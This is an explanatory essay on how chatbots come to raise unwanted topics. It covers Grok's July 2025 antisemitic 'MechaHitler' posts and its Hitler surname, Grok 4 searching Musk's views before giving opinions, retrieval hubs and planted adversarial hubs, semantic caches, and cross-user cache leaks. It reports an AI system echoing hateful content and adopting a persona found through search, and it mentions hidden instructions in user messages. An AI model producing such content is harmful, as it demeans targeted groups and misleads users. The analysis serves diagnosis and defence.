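*xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reported that xAI had also added lines to Grok's public prompt on Sunday at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time. In these lines, xAI instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". When the Hitler posts appeared two days later, many people blamed the second instruction, and xAI removed it that evening. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit, thought the connection made sense. He told Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond.

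Others thought the line was too weak to explain the posts. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that it would not have had a similar effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was a more likely cause than one line in a prompt, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. All of them were judging the wrong text, since xAI had not yet revealed the old instructions. The doubts about the model remain, however, because the old instructions are fairly similar. They encourage bluntness and imitation and contain no ideology.

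On 12 July, the date of xAI's statement, Musk blamed the foundation model, the large trained model on which a product is built. He wrote that he had spent several hours on the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He found it surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" chatbot and MechaHitler. The next day he said the reason was that the internet has a great deal of left-wing text, much less right-wing text, and little in between. On this theory, a prompt that steers the model away from one kind of text tends to push it toward the other.

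Musk published no tests to support this, and he used the same post to promise that the next foundation model would be much better. He may have been describing his attempts to write a new prompt rather than the cause of Tuesday's posts. Still, xAI's owner said the weights made the problem hard to fix, which fits poorly with the company's explanation.

### How both can be necessary

The two statements can both be true because they concern different comparisons. The appended text may entirely explain how Grok changed from Monday to Tuesday, while the weights would largely explain how Tuesday's Grok differed from another chatbot given the same text. In this invented example, engineers run two models on the same 1,000 hostile threads, with and without the old instructions, and count the hateful replies.

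| | With the old instructions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's model | 60 | 1 |
| A model with firmer training against hate speech | 2 | 0 |

Removing the instructions prevents 59 of the 60 hateful replies. Keeping the instructions but replacing the model prevents 58. These figures add up to nearly twice the total because nearly all of the replies required both the instructions and the original model, so the blame can't be divided into separate shares. An ablation of the prompt tests only the top row, so a company that stops there will correctly conclude that the prompt caused the replies but miss the model's role.

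xAI reported nothing like the bottom row. There is some indirect evidence about it in the content of the posts. In May, if the prompt that Grok recited was roughly genuine, the instruction itself supplied the subject of South Africa. In July the lines that xAI blamed supplied only a manner. Hitler and the surnames had to come from the thread, from something Grok looked up, or from what the model had learned in training. Messing noted that a model which has seen such material in training may mimic "the worst offenders on the internet". Nearly every large model has seen some, so what probably sets them apart is how well later training keeps it out of their replies.

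Twenty members of Congress made a similar point in a letter to Musk, published in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2025). They asked why an observer shouldn't conclude that Nazi ideology is in Grok's weights if Grok readily produces it once someone removes certain filters. The premise about filters seems to have come from Grok's own replies to users that "Elon's recent tweaks" had "dialed down the woke filters". Those replies are poor evidence, for the same reasons as Grok's confessions in May, and according to xAI the update added instructions and removed nothing. But the lawmakers' question still applies if a few lines about being blunt and engaging are enough to bring out praise for Hitler.

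The July incident still counts as mainly a pipeline failure if removing the old instructions was enough to stop the worst posts. Those posts did stop, but xAI also rebuilt the surrounding system and announced a filter to block hate speech before Grok posts it, so it is unclear which of these measures was enough.

### Why the public repository showed nothing

The public copy of Grok's prompts on GitHub probably misled people during the July incident. It included a suspicious line about political incorrectness, added two days before, but not the text that xAI later blamed. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison says he could not find that text's sentence about offending people in the published history. xAI called the instructions deprecated, so they must have been in use at some time. Either xAI had retired them before it began publishing its prompts, or they belonged to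 a part of the pipeline that it never published.

Willison noted that xAI was copying prompts to the repository by hand, and he urged it to automate the updates. Automation would keep xAI from deploying a new prompt and forgetting to publish it, but it might not have helped on 8 July. If the software added the old lines after loading the main prompt, an automatic copy of the main prompt would have shown no change. To expose the fault, xAI would have had to publish the complete request sent to the model, for instance the one its software produces for a harmless test post after every update. Comparing Monday's version with Tuesday's would have revealed the extra lines without anyone having to read a reply.

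The repository did record xAI's next edits, which Neumann and colleagues list. xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims on 9 July, by their dating, and on 12 July added a very similar one, which allowed such claims if "well substantiated". By then Grok was posting again and, according to Engadget, describing MechaHitler as "a bug-induced nightmare". The new permission was evidently not enough to bring back the behavior, at least with the new safeguards in place. On 15 July xAI deleted another line, with the words "never parrot the crap from context". That line looks like an attempt to stop the echoing from inside the main prompt.

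### A fixation or an echo?

The July posts are harder to classify than those from May, when Grok raised the subject even under photos of puppies. A task force of lawmakers complained in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025) that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour. That count suggests topic fixation, but it is hard to interpret without the total number of replies Grok posted in that hour, because Grok answers a great many posts. Once screenshots were circulating, many of the requests also came, as in May, from people deliberately seeking the topic.

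The limited evidence about Grok's other replies that day suggests that most conversations were not affected. Mowshowitz, who was scathing about the episode, pointed out that Grok had not become a Nazi propaganda machine "regardless of context". For example, it would still say that Trump had gutted the National Weather Service. He also quotes Anna Salamon, who spent ten minutes scanning, apparently through Grok's posts, and found some that she disliked but nothing as bad as MechaHitler. Her sample was small, but it is one of the few that nobody had selected for being outrageous.

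xAI's account makes the posts an echo, in which hostile users set the tone and Grok followed. Some cases fit this well. The name MechaHitler came from a user, and Grok at first refused to write about assaulting the real person, until people reworded the request. Messages to Grok can also contain invisible instructions, as Mowshowitz warned, so a screenshot may hide part of what provoked a reply.

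Ha reports that the historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified", and the Steinberg reply gives him some support. The post Grok was replying to, as 80,000 Hours quotes it, is hateful about white children and doesn't mention Jews. The user wanted to know who the person was, and Grok added the remark about the surname. However, whoever ran the account had probably chosen the name as bait, and other replies in the thread might already have contained the meme.

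Grok may also have gone from echoing users to raising the topic itself as the day went on. In the morning it was inconsistent, and could praise Hitler in one reply and call him a genocidal monster in the next. Later it called itself MechaHitler with one user after another. 80,000 Hours suggests that Grok, which can search X, was finding its own most notorious posts and adopting the persona from them, much as Grok 4 seems to have done days later when people asked for its surname. xAI could test this by counting in its logs how often the persona appeared each hour in replies to people who had asked about something else. The count would stay near zero all day if Grok was only echoing users, and would rise if it was picking up the persona through search.

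## Search results and trending posts that reach many conversations

Within days of Grok 4's launch in July 2025, Riley Goodside, a well-known tester of language models, asked the $300-a-month version, Grok 4 Heavy, for its surname and no other text. It answered "Hitler", according to Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025), which includes his post of 13 July. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that Grok 4 gave this answer consistently.

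xAI explained the answer on 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. Grok has no surname, so it searched the internet, and its searches picked up "a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler.'" On this account no instruction about Hitler was involved, because the name came from the search results.

### How the meme came back

The events probably went like this:

1. On 8 July a user brought up the name MechaHitler, and Grok adopted it.
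2. People shared screenshots, and news sites wrote about them. For a few days, much of what anyone had recently written about Grok concerned this name.
3. Someone asked Grok 4 for its surname. The model had nothing to go on, so it searched, and the results included the meme.
4. Grok 4 answered "Hitler", apparently reading "MechaHitler" as a first name and a surname.
5. Goodside and others posted the answer, and news sites wrote about that too.

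The articles from the last step match the question more closely than the earlier ones. A search for "Grok surname" may have returned coverage of 8 July partly because that coverage quoted Grok's remark about Cindy Steinberg's surname. The new articles reported that Grok gave its own surname as Hitler, so a later search would have been even more likely to return the wrong answer. It is unknown whether any reply drew on the new articles, and xAI changed the prompt two days after Goodside's post.

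A similar loop can form without any scandal. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes how AI-written pages first crowd other sources out of search results, and low-quality or hostile pages then get in as well. In the paper's experiments with hostile pages, an older keyword-based ranking method exposed about 19% of the harmful content, while rankers built on language models suppressed more of it. Better ranking would probably not have helped with Grok's surname, though, because the news reports were relevant to the question and neither hostile nor low in quality.

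### Searching for an opinion

xAI's statement also covered what Grok 4 did when people asked for its opinion. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, had asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions* describes his video, in which the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views" appears while the model is working. Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, then answered "Israel".

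In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports getting the same behavior on his first attempt, including a search of X limited to Musk's account. He doubted that Grok had been instructed to consult Musk, because neither the system prompt it recited to him nor its description of its search tool mentioned Musk. He guessed that the model "knows" xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so looks up Musk's view when someone asks for its own. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line of Grok's reasoning that supports this guess: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". xAI gave much the same explanation.

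The behavior depended heavily on the question. When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and produced a long answer with a comparison table. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that Grok didn't look up Musk when someone asked about the best type of mango. Even the same question could lead to different searches. In one run that Willison reproduces, Grok looked for its own past statements instead of Musk's, found none on X, searched the web, and answered "Palestine".

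That run most closely resembles the surname case, because the model was again searching the web for information about itself. In both, retrieval supplied the content, but the model initiated the search and then adopted what it found. xAI seems to have seen it this way too. On 13 July it added a comment to the system prompt, quoted by The Decoder, saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The comment concerned preferences, not the surname, but it suggests that the weights contributed a tendency to search for an identity and the search results supplied the identity itself. A run with search switched off would have helped to separate the two effects, but neither xAI's statement nor Willison's account includes one.

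People had asked for a surname or an opinion, so neither behavior was strictly topic fixation. But the surname case shows how one public event can reach many unrelated users' conversations without anyone adding it to a prompt.

### Why xAI changed the prompt and left the results alone

xAI made two main changes to its prompts. It instructed Grok to base its responses on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". For questions about Grok's identity, behavior or preferences, it added that outside sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted". In these cases Grok was to avoid searching, and to keep to the identity it already knew "even if search results are about Grok".

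These instructions govern when Grok searches and what it does with the results. xAI could not remove the articles from the web, and blocking them all from Grok's searches would have left Grok unable to answer people who wanted to know what happened on 8 July. A filter for false or low-quality pages would have let most of them through, because they accurately reported that Grok had called itself MechaHitler. Grok's mistake was to infer from these reports that MechaHitler was its surname.

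The fix also makes it harder to answer questions about Grok's behavior. To explain why Grok praised Hitler, the model needs the sources that the instruction rules out, because it has no memory of its old posts. And the fix applies only to questions about Grok, so the model could still mistake a widely reported joke about somebody else for a fact.

### Trending items in every request

Grok 4 searched when a question seemed to call for it. An operator can also add current material, such as the day's five most popular stories, to every request so that the chatbot sounds up to date. The model then receives a question about soup along with stories about an election and a storm. A good model will ignore the stories most of the time, but occasional lapses are enough to bring the same topics into many unrelated conversations.

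In the storm week of the lighthouse example, there was no such feed, and the fixation ratio stayed at 1. With a feed, all 94,000 unrelated requests that week would have contained the story of the fallen lighthouse. If the model had brought it up in 2% of them, that would have added 1,880 mentions to the usual 188 and raised the ratio to 11. An instruction to mention related news, like the one in Grok's old prompt, could lead the model to mention it more often.

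A trending feed also selects stories for their popularity, so it can pick false ones. On 4 April 2024, X began rolling out a new version of its Explore page, with headlines and summaries written by Grok. One headline that day read "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles". Iran had not attacked, though retaliation was plausible because Israel had bombed Iran's embassy in Damascus earlier that week.

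Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024) reports that the story probably began when many accounts with paid verification badges posted the same false text, X's software detected a trend, and Grok wrote it up as news. X then displayed the story in the sidebar of its main page. Human editors had written such descriptions from 2020, but Musk laid them off after he bought the company in 2022. According to Nordot, a video that circulated with the claim showed a Ukrainian strike on Sevastopol the month before. A human editor might have caught that, but the trend detector apparently responded to the number of posts.

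DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) lists mistakes that Grok went on to make about breaking news, including the conflict between India and Pakistan and the protests in Los Angeles. People had asked Grok to check those events, and the false headline was a single text that X showed to everyone, so neither case shows a chatbot raising a trending story with users who had asked about something else. The headline illustrates only the first half of the mechanism, in which a subject reaches the model only because it is popular.

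### Documents that match too many questions

Retrieval can also bring one subject into many conversations when nothing is in the news. Many chatbots search their documents using embeddings, which represent each document as a point in a space with several hundred dimensions. Software places the user's question in the same space and returns the closest documents, often 5 or 10 of them.

Some documents turn up in these lists far more often than others, a tendency known as hubness. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, measure it by counting how many times an item appears among the k nearest neighbors of the other items. For a search system, the equivalent is

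hub count of a document = number of questions whose top k results include it

Suppose a lighthouse museum's chatbot retrieves two pages for each question. Six visitors each ask about a different subject: parking, refunds, opening hours, lost property, wheelchair access or school trips. The museum has a page on each subject and a welcome page that briefly mentions them all. Every search returns the relevant page and the welcome page, so the welcome page has a hub count of 6 and the others have 1 each. If the welcome page also advertises a ghost tour, the chatbot receives that advertisement with all six questions and may mention the tour to a visitor who asked about parking.

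Hubs arise partly from geometry. Radovanović and colleagues scattered 10,000 random points in spaces with different numbers of dimensions and counted how often each point was among the five nearest neighbors of the others. The skewness of these counts, which is zero for a symmetrical spread and grows when a few points have very high counts, was about 0.1 in 3 dimensions, 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100. Points near the center of the data tend to become hubs because they are a little closer than average to all the other points.

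Even a blank text can be a hub. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (Nielsen and Hansen, 2023) examined a collection of newsgroup posts that included 268 empty or blank ones. Ten of these were each among the ten nearest neighbors of more than 100 other texts, while 252 were not near neighbors of any text. This is probably because blank texts get nearly identical embeddings, and when they tie for the top ten places, the software returns the same ten each time.

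Larger experiments give an idea of how lopsided retrieval can be. In *HypRAG*, Madhu, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran 6,980 questions against 100,000 web passages and took the top 10 results for each. With an ordinary method of computing embeddings, 74.3% of the passages never appeared in the results. The lists had only 69,800 places, so at least 30.2% of the passages had to be left out. The other omissions happened because passages appeared in more than one list, though some of those were presumably good answers to several questions.

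Madhu and colleagues also describe an extreme case in a search of Samsung television manuals. One retriever returned the same generic pages, on subjects such as picture quality and antennas, for every question. When someone asked about the guide to Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant, the language model replied that the context provided didn't mention it. The answer was useless, but the chatbot didn't start talking about antennas, which shows that a hub can put a subject into the request without the model raising it.

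In a large collection, natural hubs seem too weak to cause a widespread fixation. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, assembled 100,000 documents on finance, medicine and science and picked out the 1,000 strongest natural hubs. They tested how often each hub ranked in the top 10 results for 5,571 test queries. The median hub did so for 0.11% of them, or about six queries, which is roughly eleven times the rate for an average document. Even a hub near the top of the range reached only 0.29%. If the chatbot mentioned that hub's subject every time it retrieved the hub, about three replies in a thousand would contain it.

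Small collections are riskier because each page is retrieved more often. A support chatbot that retrieves five of its fifty help pages for each question puts the average page into a tenth of all requests, even without hubness. Popular subjects can also take up more than their share of the results, and *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) argues that they crowd out niche topics even when the training data is balanced.

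Planted hubs can be the top result for far more queries than natural ones. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of an image search with 25,000 queries. The most common natural hub was the top result for 102 of them, while a planted hub was the top result for more than 21,000.

Operators can find hubs by counting retrievals. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that runs thousands of sample queries, records how often each document appears, and checks whether the queries that return it cover many unrelated subjects. On a million ordinary web passages, the scanner gave 99.9% a suspicion score of 5 or less, and every passage it flagged scored below 10. Planted hubs in other collections scored 13 to 17. Reading the documents is a less reliable way to find hubs. Pathak and Sharma found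 that overview and definition passages were no more hub-like than random ones, so a hub may not look like a general introduction such as a museum's welcome page.

### Signs that a topic came from retrieval

A topic that enters through a search or a trending feed should rise and fall with its coverage. Grok, for example, could hardly have found the meme about itself before 8 July. As in the storm week, a rise counts only if it occurs in replies to unrelated requests. A hub's subject instead appears when the operator adds the document or rebuilds the search index, and it can stay for months without any news.

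The wording of the replies can help identify their source, especially when they repeat a mistake. If a chatbot gives many users the same wrong date, and only one article contains that date, the article is a likely source. The operator can check whether the article was in the logged requests. Outsiders have to be more careful, as with the prompt that Grok recited in May. When Grok 4 Heavy appeared to print its system prompt, Willison pointed out that the model might have found the regular Grok 4's prompt through a search.

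The most direct test is to turn retrieval off and see whether the topic disappears. In some products, including Claude's, this also changes the system prompt, so a cleaner test leaves search on and replaces the results with neutral pages. If the topic disappears, retrieval was necessary for the fault, though the model may have contributed too. If the topic persists, retrieval may still have been its original source. A model trained after July 2025 could have learned the MechaHitler story from the same articles that Grok 4 found by searching, or the software may be reusing an old stored answer.

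## Caches shared between users

If a chatbot's software caches a reply while the system prompt contains a bad line, it may keep sending that reply to users after engineers have removed the line. Whether this can happen depends on what the cache stores. A prompt cache stores the results of computation on the prompt, a retrieval cache stores fetched documents, and a semantic cache stores whole answers.

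### What each cache can pass on

A prompt cache stores keys and values, which are lists of numbers the model computes as it reads a text and refers back to as it writes. OpenAI explains in its developer guide that its cache stores these numbers, not the text, and works only when the opening of a new request exactly matches that of an earlier one. The model still writes a new reply each time, so identical requests can get different answers.

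A prompt cache that works properly therefore can't add a topic. It also can't keep a retired instruction in effect, because the corrected prompt stops matching the saved one where the change begins. Only a bug could make the cache spread a topic, for instance by attaching the numbers saved for one company's prompt to everyone's requests.

A retrieval cache can spread a topic while working as designed. It saves search results so that the next person who asks the same thing gets the same pages. Search engines have long stored result pages this way, and some newer systems also reuse results for vector searches that are similar but not identical, according to Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*. If such a cache had saved the results for "Grok surname" in the week of the MechaHitler articles, later searches for it would return those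 articles until the entry expired, even if a new search would have found something better. But the model still writes each reply, so it may ignore a page that doesn't fit the question.

A semantic cache has no such safeguard, because it returns a finished answer without calling the model. It is designed to share answers between users. AWS's *Overview of semantic caching* recommends it for product FAQ bots and IT help desks, where many people ask the same thing, and lists consistent answers as a benefit. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AWS and Microsoft both use such caches across different customers.

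### How a semantic cache matches questions

As in a document search, an embedding model turns each new question into a list of numbers, the vector q. The software compares it with the vector k of each stored question, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, k) = (q · k) ÷ (|q| × |k|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

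If the closest stored question scores above a threshold, the user gets the answer stored with it. Otherwise the model writes a new reply, which the software stores for the next person. Traefik's *Semantic Cache*, the manual for one such product, describes this sequence.

In the following example, all the numbers are invented. The lighthouse museum's chatbot starts the day with an empty cache. The first visitor asks, "How do I book the ghost tour?", and the software stores the reply, which gives dates and prices. A thousand other visitors then ask the questions below. (Assume that these are not close enough to one another to match.)

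| Later question | Visitors | Similarity to the stored question | Ghost tour answer at 0.95? | At 0.85? | At 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can I reserve a place on the ghost tour? | 20 | 0.97 | yes | yes | yes |
| How do I cancel the ghost tour? | 10 | 0.93 | no | yes | yes |
| How do I book a school trip? | 40 | 0.88 | no | yes | yes |
| How do I book a table in the café? | 130 | 0.84 | no | no | yes |
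| What time do you open? | 300 | 0.78 | no | no | yes |
| Where can I park? | 500 | 0.71 | no | no | no |

The cache works well at a threshold of 0.95. At 0.85, 40 of the 970 visitors who asked about something else (4%) hear about the ghost tour. At 0.75, 470 of them (48%) do, mostly because the lower threshold also matches a very common question.

The fault also persists because visitors who ask about opening times get the stored answer, so the model never writes the right one for the cache to store. The topic that spreads can depend only on which question came first. If the first question of the day had been about opening times, people trying to book the ghost tour would have received the opening times instead.

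### How often the match is wrong

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) measured wrong matches on two public datasets. One has 60,000 chat prompts, many of them paraphrases of each other, and the other has 150,000 queries from a search log. Percentages in the table are shares of all requests.

| Threshold | Chat prompts answered from the cache | Chat prompts answered wrongly | Search queries answered from the cache | Search queries answered wrongly |
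|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

At 0.80, about 40% of the answers that search users got from the cache were labeled wrong. The true error rates are probably lower. People who checked a sample without seeing the labels found that the datasets often mark a match as wrong when the stored answer would have been good enough. This was true of about 80% of the supposed errors at similarities between 0.97 and 0.99.

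Strict thresholds don't reliably solve the problem. Cui and colleagues tested fixed thresholds of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 on five streams of questions, with limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on the share of wrong answers. With each threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in five or six of the fifteen combinations of stream and limit, and in the worst case it was about ten times the limit.

*TweakLLM* (2025) used a much lower threshold, 0.70, on pairs of questions from Quora and reported that about 10% of the cached answers didn't fit the question. That is better than the result for the search queries at 0.80, so a threshold means little without the embedding model and questions it was used with. An engineer who replaces the embedding model but keeps the old threshold could accidentally make the cache accept weaker matches.

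No similarity threshold can separate right matches from wrong ones if a wrong match scores higher than a right one. Xin and Abouelseoud point out that "How do I pause my subscription" is very close to "how do I cancel my subscription" but needs a different answer. A threshold low enough to accept some true paraphrases will accept this pair too. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) found that business questions with different answers often have similarity scores above 0.95. Similarity alone would have accepted all 146 of the test questions that should not have matched, though this result does not measure the rate in ordinary traffic.

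Even a perfect match between questions doesn't guarantee a good answer. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) gives an example in which two people ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps, and the stored answer is the Matterhorn. The cache matches the questions correctly but will return the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

One remedy is to have a second model check whether the stored answer fits before the user sees it. Xin and Abouelseoud tried this with an off-the-shelf model, which did slightly better than a plain threshold on the chat prompts and worse on the search queries. After extra training on examples from each dataset, the model beat the threshold in all 18 tests on three datasets. But on several years of customer-support messages to Comcast, the same kind of training made the model worse, because the share of reusable answers rose from 1% in the training period to about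 5% later.

These error rates don't measure topic fixation, which requires the errors to concentrate on a few stored answers. A cache could give thousands of people thousands of different wrong answers without repeating any one topic. Errors would be more likely to concentrate if a stored question were a hub, meaning that it was close to many unrelated questions. At strict thresholds, the wrong answer tends to stay near the user's subject, as with pausing and canceling. If a person asks about parking and gets an answer about ghosts, the cause is probably a very loose threshold or a fault in the cache's key.

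### Keys and expiry

The cache key is the information the software uses to look up a stored answer. In a semantic cache, it normally includes the question's vector, and it should include anything else that changes the right answer. TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for running AI models, frames the design problem as "Which requests are allowed to share an answer?" It notes that two support questions can mean the same thing and still need different answers, because the customers have different plans or live in different regions.

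Leaving the user out of the cache key is the most dangerous omission. In a hypothetical example from an engineering post on tianpan.co (2026), Jane and Bob both write that they can't log in and include their email addresses. The messages are similar enough to match, so Bob receives the reply intended for Jane, with her password reset link. Leaving out the language is less harmful but easier to notice. Some embedding models place translations close together, so a question in German can return an answer in Norwegian.

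Leaving the date out of the cache key can spread a topic much further. Suppose 2,000 people a day ask the museum's chatbot "What's on today?" On the day of the storm, the correct answer is that the museum has closed because the lighthouse fell down. If the key includes the date, 2,000 people get this answer. If it doesn't, and the entry never expires, 60,000 people hear about the storm over the next 30 days, most of them after the museum has reopened. The model's answer was correct when it was generated, and the model would give a correct answer again if the software called it.

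Computing the vector from the whole rendered request would be even worse. If every request opens with the same 5,000 words of instructions and ends with a ten-word question, the vectors may be nearly identical. Many embedding models also cut off long texts, which could remove the question. Every user would then match the first stored answer, whatever the threshold. Of the mistakes described here, this one would come closest to producing the pattern of thousands of strangers hearing about one subject.

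How long an entry should last depends on how quickly the answer changes. In TrueFoundry's examples, instructions for setting up a login system may stay correct for days, but an answer about whether a service is working can be wrong within minutes. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a semantic cache on questions whose answers changed. When the researchers removed a statistical safety margin that had limited the use of stored answers, the cache answered about 85% of the questions, and stale answers rose to between 100 and 536 per 10,000.

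A cache can also store a reply that was bad from the start. PyImageSearch, a tutorial site, warns that a cache may save an error message by accident and then serve it repeatedly. Traefik's product guards against this by storing only replies with the status code 200, which means the request succeeded. This check doesn't keep out replies that raise an unwanted topic, because a reply about South Africa to a question about HBO has the same code as a good answer.

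If engineers restore an old prompt but the cache still returns responses generated with the bad one, the topic will persist, and they may wrongly conclude that the fault is in the model's weights. They need to clear or bypass the cache before judging whether the rollback worked.

### Leaks between users, and an empty record

In the best-known failure of a shared cache in a chatbot, some ChatGPT users saw titles from other people's chat histories in their sidebars on 20 March 2023. OpenAI traced this to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that connected its servers to a cache of user information.

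The library reused a pool of connections. On each connection, requests went into one queue and responses came out of another. If the server canceled a request after sending it but before collecting the response, the response stayed in the queue, and the next request on that connection could receive it. Usually the data was of the wrong type and caused an error. Sometimes the type matched, and the software accepted another person's data as valid. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI made a change to its server that sharply increased the number of canceled requests, and the mix-ups became more common.

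The bug may also have exposed payment details, such as the last four digits of a card number, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI patched the library and added checks that cached data belongs to the user requesting it.

The incident proves that a cache can carry content from one user to another. Each person received whatever response was left on the connection, so the incident doesn't show topic fixation, which would require the same content to reach many people.

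A more recent leak involved the numbers that a model computes from a prompt. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, the open-source software that ran the model. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) gives the details. Cloudflare had set the model to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the memory for processing them had room for only 681,280. SGLang marked longer prompts as rejected, but a later check tested only whether a request had finished, so it let them through. The model then read memory that still held other customers' data. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026) explains that such software normally overwrites old data instead of clearing it, because that is faster.

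Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, this put other customers' data into 155 responses. Cloudflare's tests before launch checked status codes and whether text arrived, but not whether the answers were correct. Again, the other customers' data came from whoever had used the model shortly before, so it had no common subject.

The evidence for a third case is much weaker. On 5 June 2026, users of Anthropic's API reported receiving answers to other people's prompts, according to cside's *AI API security* (2026). The company behind that post sells security software, and it acknowledges that Anthropic had not confirmed a leak. Anthropic's incident report described elevated errors and didn't mention exposed data, as VPN Central's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* (2026) notes. Nobody has publicly established the cause. (A caching bug can also do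 harm without crossing between users, like the one that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning within a session in Claude Code in March and April 2026.)

There seems to be no public report of a shared cache causing topic fixation. The mechanism is established, but the incident record is empty.

The lack of public cases may reflect underreporting as much as how caches behave. Semantic caches suit help desks and FAQ bots, and a shop whose support bot talks about ghost tours for an afternoon has little reason to publish an analysis. Even large companies can be vague at first. Cloudflare initially described its leak on its status page only as "increased errors", and the full account appeared almost seven weeks later. Still, semantic caching has been in use for several years, and users would probably have shared screenshots of a dramatic case at a major chatbot.

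### Signs of a stored answer

For outsiders, the most useful sign of a shared cache is near-identical wording. A model rarely writes the same paragraph twice under ordinary settings, while a cache repeats its stored answer exactly. Identical replies to different questions are stronger evidence than identical replies to the same question, because an operator can set a model's randomness so low that it gives nearly the same answer each time a question is asked. Varied wording doesn't rule out a cache, though. *TweakLLM* proposes having a small model adapt each stored answer to the new question, which could spread one topic in many phrasings.

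Response speed can also help show whether an answer came from a cache. AWS says its semantic cache answers in milliseconds instead of seconds. In the test on business questions, cached answers took 408 milliseconds on average and new ones took 3,420. If an unwanted paragraph arrives after the usual pause and at the usual pace, it probably came from the model. But a prompt cache also shortens the wait, so a modest gain in speed doesn't show that the answer itself was cached.

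A cache fault may also affect only some regions or apps. OpenAI keeps its prompt cache on individual machines and doesn't share entries across regional boundaries. If an operator divides a semantic cache in the same way, a bad entry in Frankfurt will reach only the users whose requests go there. Traefik's product stores answers streamed word by word separately from answers that arrive all at once, so one app could show the fault while another on the same server doesn't. Companies also release new models region by region, so regional clustering alone can't show whether the fault is in the cache or the model.

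The decisive test is to send the same request with the cache switched off. In Traefik's product, one response header shows whether the request hit, missed or bypassed the cache, and another shows the distance between the new question and the stored one. If the topic appears on hits and never on bypassed requests, it comes from the stored answer. The retrieval cache needs a separate test, since a request that bypasses the stored answers can still receive stored documents.

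Clearing the cache is a cruder test, and it destroys evidence unless someone first saves a copy of the entry. That copy, with the original question and creation time, can show whether the answer was bad when the model wrote it or only reached the wrong people. If the topic comes back after the cache is cleared, something upstream is still producing it. OpenAI doesn't let developers clear its prompt cache manually, but a small change at the start of the prompt prevents a match and has much the same effect.

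## Claude Code, March and April 2026: three product changes

In spring 2026, users complained that the quality of Claude Code had declined and that it had become forgetful and repetitive. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem Anthropic published on 23 April, attributes the problems to three changes to the harness, the software that surrounds the model and runs its tools. Many users had believed that Anthropic had degraded the model itself. The complaints were not about a topic fixation, but the case is relevant to diagnosing fixations because it shows how changes to settings and prompts can make a model seem worse.

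| Change | In effect | Models | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who kept the default |
| Earlier reasoning cleared on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Users of any of the three models |

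### Less reasoning by default

Claude usually writes out some reasoning before it acts, and an "effort" setting influences how much. Claude Code sends this setting to the model with each request. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the results slightly worse and most tasks much faster, so on 4 March the company made medium the default.

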